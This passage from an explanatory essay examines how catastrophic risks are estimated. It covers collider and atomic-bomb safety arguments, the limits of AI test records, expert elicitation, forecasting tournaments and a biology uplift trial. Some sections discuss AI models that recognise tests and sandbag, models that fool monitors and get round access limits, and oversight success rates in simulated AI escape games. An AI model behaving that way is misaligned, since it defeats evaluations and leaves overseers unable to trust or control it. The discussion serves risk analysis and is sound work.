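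Usually nobody knows one of the formula's inputs, the risk if the argument is flawed. The "one in a million" above comes from two suppositions, and an official who quoted it as an estimate would be replacing one unsupported number with another. Working backwards from the total risk is more useful. If a developer wants officials to accept a total risk of one in a million, and its argument has a one-in-100 chance of being flawed, the developer also has to show that the risk would be below one in 10,000 even if the argument were flawed.

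### Particle colliders

Physicists have made this kind of argument about particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory started up, some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert all the matter it met and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and haven't destroyed the Moon or the stars. One group calculated from this that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

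Their calculation had about 30 steps. Assuming a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, Ord and colleagues put the chance of at least one error at 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety case. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

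The physicists had also misread their own numbers. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that the figures were upper bounds, so the true risk could be zero. But anyone who relies on a bound alone must be willing to accept a risk that high. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the bound was two in 100 million. Multiplying that by six billion people gives 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of CERN's safety panel called this multiplication "absurd".

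The group that calculated the bound also wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at a risk of two in 100 million per run, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be 63%. Anyone who knew how to calculate cumulative risk could have caught the error without understanding strangelets.

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was black holes. The physicists' case was better constructed because it didn't depend on a single argument. Any tiny black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have exposed the Earth to the same danger. If that was wrong too, dangerous black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the others fail. But no human argument is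 reliable enough to support a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which one of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

Ord and colleagues weren't satisfied even with the stacked arguments. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be "overly bold" to assume this without a further argument.

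This seems too demanding. A mistake in a safety paper removes a reason for reassurance, but it doesn't give a reason to expect disaster, and the strangelet scenario needed several speculative hypotheses to be true at once. Ord and colleagues accept something similar about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world. Disagreements about colliders are mostly about how plausible the mechanism was to begin with.

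AI is less like the pencil example, because heads of AI companies and many researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that worrying about tiny probabilities would prohibit almost everything, and replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure of this kind concerns the first atomic bomb. Some of the physicists who worked on it wondered whether the explosion might start a nuclear chain reaction in the air or the sea and burn up the planet. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In Buck's account, as retold in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided to go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three in a million, and it came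 out slightly lower.

The surviving calculation contains no such number. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote it up in 1946, a year after the first test, so it may not match the wartime work exactly. They compared the energy that nuclear reactions in heated air would release with the energy the air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were always larger and concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

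They did calculate a "safety factor", the ratio of energy lost to energy gained. A safety factor of two would mean that the air loses energy twice as fast as it gains it. It would not mean a 50% chance of disaster. They also mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way, and recommended more research. Kent found nothing in the report from which to derive a probability.

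Time reported that Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, had told a Senate committee, without giving a number, that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". When Kent contacted him through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the three in a million figure "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, so he probably did give that figure. Even a reader who had never seen the physics could have been suspicious of a calculated risk that fell just under the limit Compton had set.

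*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant", named after this episode, as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The paper calls the Compton story apocryphal and gives Compton's figure as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's. In 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the constant for the systems they intend to build.

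The paper gives some idea of what a calculation might involve. Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games in which one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. They then estimated how well people could control a much stronger AI through a series of models, each overseeing the next. For a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, they projected that oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape from an AI company and 51.7% of the time in a debate game, where a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. They describe the games as simplified and want to repeat the exercise in more realistic settings. Until somebody knows which game most resembles controlling a real system, a company could change its constant a great deal by choosing a different game.

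There is still a case for asking companies for probabilities. Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, want companies to publish them even when they are guesses, so that others can criticise them. They consider disaster the most likely result of building superintelligence, so they expect honest numbers to look bad. Littlewood and Strigini also defend probabilities, because a properly stated one can reveal how little confidence anyone should have. A company that answered Tegmark with "somewhere between 0.1% and 50%", and gave its reasons, would be more informative than one that answered "three in a million".

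### Clean test records for AI

AI developers have a big advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many of their tests cheaply. Suppose a developer runs three million automated conversations and never sees a particular failure. If those conversations are like real ones, the failure rate is probably below one in a million. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 100 failures daily.

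The rule of three also applies only to independent trials. A developer might write 30 scenarios and run 100 slightly reworded versions of each. If the AI system responds the same way to every version of a scenario, 3,000 results without a failure provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

Tests also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to a different one. A developer can't sample in advance from everything people will do with a general-purpose AI system.

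A clean record strictly applies only to the version that produced it, and AI developers change versions much more often than aircraft makers do. Experience with earlier versions adds only limited evidence about a new one. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe, that leaves a one-in-12 chance that the eleventh causes one. This forecast is far too pessimistic because people do know other things about AI models, but any further reassurance has to come from that knowledge. The formula also assumes that the eleventh model is like the first ten, but developers usually build new models to be more capable.

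Unlike a pump or a wing, an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently. Collman and colleagues expect highly capable models to be able to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. If a system recognises 90% of 3,000 tests and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 300 are evidence of how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, so the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the clean record sets no limit, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The developer may not know what share the system recognised.

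Even without sandbagging, tests of dangerous abilities are better at showing that an ability exists than that it doesn't. A system that fails to complete a difficult cyberattack in a test might succeed with better instructions, further training or new tools. Collman and colleagues therefore treat test results as a lower bound on what a system can do, and criticise several companies' early-2025 frameworks for treating them as a measure of its actual abilities.

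A clean test record is still useful. A large and varied set of tests can rule out common failures under the tested conditions, and can show that a new version fails less often than the last. But it can't show that a risk is anywhere near as low as one in a billion, so a developer that claims a very small risk needs other evidence.

In aviation, evidence that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely comes largely from design. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They criticise safety cases for advanced AI for relying too much on developers finding no problems just before release, and want the argument to begin before training and continue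 until the system is retired. This is sensible, but harder to do for a neural network than for an aircraft, because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates.

Developers can also combine safeguards, as the LHC's physicists combined arguments. But an AI system that can fool a monitoring system might also be good at getting around a separate restriction on its access. The developer would need evidence that the safeguards don't tend to fail together, and testing for rare joint failures has the same problem that Butler and Finelli found with redundant software.

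## How far can experts' probabilities be trusted?

When analysts can't get a probability from records or tests, they ask experts for one, as SaferAI did to estimate how much AI helps a ransomware gang. How well this works depends partly on the method used to ask them, and probably more on whether the experts know anything relevant.

### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, each expert answers alone, reads a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then answers again, sometimes for several rounds. The experts usually don't know who gave which answer, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without embarrassment.

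*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they considered at least a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm within five years. If those 18 risks were unrelated, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they tended to occur together, it could be as low as 10%. The study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, so an expert thinking about money and an expert thinking about deaths were answering very different questions, and extra rounds of the survey don't fix that.

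In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which Murray and colleagues used for SaferAI's ransomware scenario, experts answer privately, hold a discussion, and then answer privately again. They give their lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

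Researchers mostly agree that a structured group is less biased than a lone expert, according to Hanea, McBride and colleagues in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. They agree much less about the details. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that the usual recommendations lacked evidence for almost every choice of method. A developer that names a respected protocol has therefore told officials how it consulted its experts, but little about whether their answers are right.

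### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, proposed a more demanding approach in the 1980s. Experts answer the questions being studied, along with about ten others from their own field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each one, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

The organiser then gives each expert two scores, which Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* calls the calibration score and the information score. The calibration score measures how surprising the expert's misses would be if the stated ranges were right. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should miss about once. Such an expert would miss five or more only about one time in 600, so anyone who does gets a very low score. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because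 an expert could otherwise avoid misses by answering "between zero and a billion" every time. The organiser multiplies the two scores to decide how much weight to give the expert's other answers, and poor scorers may get none.

Experts often judge their own uncertainty badly, even on questions about their own subjects. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 professional studies in which 530 experts gave ranges for their answers to 580 questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed a calibration test at the 5% level, meaning that results as bad as theirs would occur less than one time in 20 if their ranges were right.

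Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from about 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest. Weighted panels scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. In an earlier paper, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that weighted panels did better in 32 of 33 studies, but that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which biases the result in favor of weighting.

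The weights helped only by narrowing the panel's ranges. The weighted panels were slightly worse calibrated than the equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54 on a scale where a perfect assessor averages 0.5). An official who mainly fears false precision might reasonably prefer equal weights.

A large part of the benefit also comes from averaging the probabilities experts give to each value, rather than the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts think is almost impossible. Averaging the probabilities spreads the answer over 0 to 11, which reflects their disagreement. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle values was 533. Averaging their probabilities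 gave a middle value close to the true answer of 200, whether or not the experts were weighted.

Across all the studies, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging experts' middle values produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with weights based on the known-answer questions. The second figure means a 39% reduction in error (1 − 1/1.65), not the 65% they report. Equal weights alone reduced error by 32%. Using the known-answer questions therefore cut the remaining error by only about an eighth, and this comparison apparently used the same questions for weighting and testing.

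Researchers dispute whether Cooke's method really produces that gain and whether the gain is worth the trouble. Early tests on fresh questions gave uneven results. The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 questions with known answers, and Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Seven experts each had all the weight in some recalculations and none in others. Good questions also take time to find, and few analysts know how to run the procedure.

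Cooke's best answer to the sceptics is a shuffling test. If experts differ only by luck, randomly swapping answers among them should produce panels much like the real ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies, so some experts are better calibrated than others. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, where weighting the experts would achieve nothing. Cooke invented the method he is defending, but he has published all the data.

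The human and AI panels that estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe both report unweighted medians. There are many possible known-answer questions about AI, such as next year's test scores or the results of experiments still in progress. Hemming, a conservation scientist, and her colleagues have shown how to add Cooke's weights to the IDEA protocol, so SaferAI could do the same. It is harder to tell whether an expert who predicts test scores well also knows how likely a catastrophe is.

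### When there is nobody to ask

Granger Morgan's 2014 paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, separates topics on which experts have knowledge that supports predictions from topics on which they don't. A virologist who has watched many cell cultures die can say something useful about the next one, but AI specialists have no past cases of AI permanently disempowering humanity to learn from. They may still know more than an official about how AI systems work, but that may not be enough to tell a 1% risk from a 10% one.

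Overconfidence is another of Morgan's main concerns. Cooke's results justify it, since most experts gave poor ranges even on familiar subjects where the answers could be checked. There is little reason to expect better ranges for an unprecedented event, and no feedback would reveal the mistake.

Morgan also warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to research. Elicitation should draw on the best research available, and analysts should use it only if too little will be known by the time someone has to decide. By that rule, a developer that could measure how much its AI system helps a novice in a laboratory shouldn't ask a panel of experts to guess. For much of AI risk, a suitable panel is also hard to assemble, because few people know both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a workshop on AI risk modelling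 gave this shortage as a reason to consider AI systems as substitute experts, but worried that nobody had validated them.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was the most elaborate attempt so far to get good probabilities of human extinction. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants worked through four stages, and the Institute rewarded them both for their own accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Because no one could be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, the Institute scored some of the long-range answers by how well participants predicted one another's forecasts.

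The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few people changed their minds after months of argument.

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of 172. Participants were badly surprised by AI:

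| What happened | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

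The AI experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about how fast AI would improve, but that doesn't show that their 3% deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%, because how fast AI improves is a separate question from whether it kills everyone. The superforecasters also did better than the experts on the tournament's climate questions. They expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, the experts expected $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. If specialists generally tend to expect rapid progress in their own technology, that would produce both results.

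Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The questions favored these simple rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast, but still no better than assuming that trends would continue.

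The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were most accurate on short-range questions didn't hold consistently higher or lower views of long-term risk, from AI or from other dangers, than the least accurate. This is the most important result for officials, because if accurate forecasters had tended to give similar probabilities of catastrophe, that would have been a reason to favour those probabilities. The comparison, between the top and bottom quarters of participants, used only 38 questions, so it could have missed a modest relationship. More questions will resolve in 2030.

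### A biorisk forecast and a laboratory trial

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Institute's 2025 study, asked specialists about human-caused epidemics, a nearer and better-understood danger than extinction. It asked them to suppose that, in the first quarter of 2026, an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test, and then to forecast the risk of such an epidemic in 2028. Under that condition, their forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. A later experiment tested one of the beliefs behind their answers.

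Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants thought AI wouldn't do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. So it seems the experts' forecast should now be 1.5%.

The study itself gives reasons for doubt. The specialists also considered a scenario in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and their median risk for that was 1.25%. This is surely more dangerous than a chatbot scoring well on a test, yet the forecast for it was slightly lower. Both medians are uncertain, so the order may be an accident, but the influenza figure ought to be clearly higher. The experts seem to have given much the same answer, somewhat over 1%, for any worrying AI ability. They did respond strongly to safeguards, lowering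 the 1.25% to 0.4% if there were protections against tricking the AI and compulsory screening of customers who order synthetic DNA.

The 1.5% also depends on a belief that test scores predict what people can do in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial of 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus often used in gene therapy. Participants received no instructions or list of materials. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models, including o3, without the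 filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI still seemed to help with parts of the work. People who had it were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

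Results on computer-based tasks look very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The AI models alone often did better than the novices they were helping. Answering a troubleshooting question takes different skills from keeping cells alive, and the AI models in the laboratory trial frequently gave the novices wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

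The trial therefore undermines the argument that the risk is 1.5% because o3 matched the virologists. The specialists presumably raised their forecast because they took such a score as a sign that a model would be of practical help. But when people with no experience used o3 and its rivals, the models helped only slightly at best.

The trial is much weaker evidence that AI adds no risk. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people in either group finished, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. A non-significant result would occur about 95% of the time if AI had no effect and 64% of the time if it doubled the odds. Someone who had thought those two possibilities equally likely should therefore move only from 50% to about 60% confidence in no effect after a non-significant result. The AI group did slightly worse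 in the trial, which justifies a bit more confidence.

The trial has other limits. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the trial didn't include trained biologists, who might get more from AI because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. It also tested models from mid-2025, so an official in late 2026 can't use it to show that current AI models give novices little help. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

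The trial does offer a check on one published risk model. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, had earlier written the bioterrorism model for GovAI, which assumes an uplift of 10 percentage points among science graduates. The trial's counts imply an upper limit of roughly 7 points on its own tasks, which were probably easier. Righetti's figure therefore looks too high for mid-2025 models and inexperienced people with eight weeks, though a graduate with a year might do better. This is an example of Morgan's advice in practice, because an experiment replaced part of a guess and made the remaining guesses easier to see.

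The Institute had also asked 77 forecasters to predict the trial's result. As Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report, most of them overestimated how well the novices would do, with and without AI:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
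| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Only 17 virologists took part, so the ranking of the groups is a little uncertain. Still, the same kinds of people who underestimated AI's test scores overestimated its usefulness in a laboratory. Adjusting every expert forecast to assume faster AI progress would have made the laboratory forecast less accurate.

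After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their definition of an outbreak was slightly broader than the 2025 study's because it included events that caused either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. The forecasters said their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Because they named a result that would raise their estimate, 0.2% is more useful to an official than most expert probabilities. It may still be inaccurate, since the middle half of the forecasts in the first survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

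### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think officials should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic that an estimate is sound, and that none of them works for this risk.

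Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. People have tried using the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in judging whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Without past cases, a forecaster might rely on a tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any that people have seen hit Earth, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics connecting size to frequency. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI will develop or how governments might regulate it.

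The remaining option is to trust the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another.

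This example makes the problem look harder than it is. Its events are spread evenly between impossible and certain, so the second forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and then by half a percentage point on average. Anyone who suspected a forecaster of exaggerating rare dangers would ask about rare dangers. If the forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance was one in a million, almost certainly none would happen, and by the rule of three 1% would look too high. But the result would matter only if those events resembled an AI catastrophe, and nobody can list 300 that do. This lack of a reference class is the main objection, and the absence of a correlation in the tournament supports it.

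Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The two leave out possible reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a political principle, and an official could start from a different one, as drug regulators do when they require the manufacturer to show that a medicine is safe.

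The strongest reply came from a reader of the essay, who argued that if nobody knows the probability, nobody can be confident that it is low, and uncertainty alone can't settle whether to restrict AI. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless state that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement about an unprecedented event. They recommend policies that make sense across the range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why such policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

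Defenders of forecasting add that officials still make a judgement about the risk when they refuse to write it down. Someone who votes against a safety law has decided that the risk doesn't justify the law's cost, and a stated probability at least lets others see that assumption and argue with it. This is a good reason to publish probabilities along with their reasons, but not to put 3% into a cost-benefit calculation, where changing it to 0.38% would cut the expected deaths to about an eighth and might reverse the decision.

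The objection also weakens as the question gets narrower. Righetti's model used historical cases and a reference class for parts of the path to a biological attack, and the laboratory trial measured another part. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because people can check them against outcomes. The tournament's milestone forecasts were poor, but people know that only because the questions had answers. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but that officials can describe uncertainty in ways that don't require a single probability.

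### AI forecasters

AI models have recently become very good at forecasting, and they can answer thousands of questions. The main comparison with people is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasters give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers. According to Epoch AI, the "dataset" questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and the "market" questions come from websites where people trade or post predictions.

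In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, built by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

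The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how well they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this compares improving AI systems with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute concedes that its estimate grows less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

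Dominus (2026) points out in *The copier line* that ForecastBench's market questions give forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, human and AI, and none had beaten that price after allowing for the number of tests. The Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest. Their parity on these questions may therefore mean mostly that both are good at judging when to keep the market price.

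The Forecasting Research Institute offers the July result as "some basis" for trusting AI models' forecasts of catastrophe, such as the 6% by 2050 on its dashboard. The result gives some reason to think that the models can weigh evidence as well as skilled people. But for human extinction they have no long run of past cases to work from, and no well-informed market price, because nobody could collect on a winning bet. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* thought AI did best on questions with plenty of data and struggled where data were sparse. Even if the models fully matched superforecasters, they would only be as good as a group whose short-range accuracy, in the 2022 tournament, had no detectable connection with their views on extinction.

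Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench hasn't yet covered the technical questions most relevant to AI risk, and suggest adapting such tests to include them. The laboratory trial provides one such question. The Institute's human forecasters have already predicted that if somebody repeats the trial with 2026 models, 7% of the novices with AI will complete the core tasks. AI forecasters could record their own predictions of the same figure before the next trial begins.

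## Can laypeople judge between disagreeing experts, and would a science court help?

After months of argument in the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert still put the risk of human extinction from AI at about eight times the median superforecaster's figure. An official advised by one person from each group can't redo their reasoning but still has to decide how much weight to give each. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem and asks whether people who remain novices can ever have good reasons for trusting one expert over another.

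The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought laypeople can sometimes judge between disagreeing experts. He listed five sources of evidence that don't require them to master the subject: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. Other philosophers have since refined or attacked the list, often using climate change as the test case. AI risk is a harder test because AI researchers don't largely agree, as climate scientists do.

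### Arguments

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice can't check. But a novice can still see whether the experts answer objections. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows the subject better. Goldman admits this test is delicate, because a well-coached witness also answers quickly and smoothly. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects a prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

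A cruder test, but one that is harder to game, is whether someone responds to the evidence against their claim. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, imagines someone who rejects evolution saying that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series that runs from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale. The other person repeats that there are no such fossils, and a layperson who knows nothing about whales can see that this isn't a reply.

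This test should work on some AI risk estimates. Anyone can ask SaferAI why it assumed more ransomware attempts than its own maximum, or ask xAI why it dropped its 1-in-20 limit, and see whether the answer addresses the question. The test doesn't help much with estimates of extinction risk, since Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics answer each other. Anderson also warns that silence counts against an expert only if the expert has clearly heard the objection.

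### Agreement

It seems natural to side with the majority of experts. Goldman shows with a little probability theory that this can be a mistake. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a novice starts out thinking that "yes" and "no" are equally likely. When the expert answers "yes", the odds become

0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 to 1,

so the novice should now be 80% confident. If a second expert, equally good and working independently, also answers "yes", the odds rise to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second expert merely repeats whatever the first one says, the novice has learned nothing new and should stay at 80%. The same is true of a third follower, or a hundredth.

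Three independent experts can therefore outweigh ten who all follow the same leader. The three give odds of 64 to 1 and the ten give only 4 to 1 the other way, which leaves odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the smaller group. Experts can read each other's work and still count separately. A scientist who looks hard for mistakes in a colleague's work and then agrees with it adds evidence, because she might have found one. Her agreement counts as long as she would be more likely to agree if her colleague were right than if her colleague were wrong.

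A novice usually can't tell when agreement among experts is groupthink. Neil Levy points out that all scientists rely on each other's findings and that the right amount of reliance differs from field to field, so only an insider can recognise when there is too much. People who reject mainstream climate science accuse climate scientists of this kind of groupthink.

AI researchers' answers to the 2023 survey were spread so widely that there is no majority view on AI extinction risk for laypeople to follow. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until the experts reach a consensus. That is reasonable for a private citizen, but an official may have to decide this year whether to change the law, and waiting for a consensus would mean deciding to leave it unchanged.

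It is also doubtful that the experts on either side formed their views independently. Many AI researchers work for the same few companies, and many people who worry about extinction have read the same few books and essays. Open letters with many signatures are especially weak evidence. Anderson describes a petition against the consensus on global warming with a claimed 31,072 signatures. Only 1,400 of the signers said they had a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* contacted a random sample of 30 people who claimed such doctorates, it found one active researcher, and six who said they would no longer sign.

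### Credentials, interests and track records

Anderson ranks people's expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields and active researchers, to leaders in the field with major prizes. She thinks the weight we give testimony should rise steeply near the top. In AI, people at the top disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have repeatedly warned that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun has dismissed the idea as nonsense.

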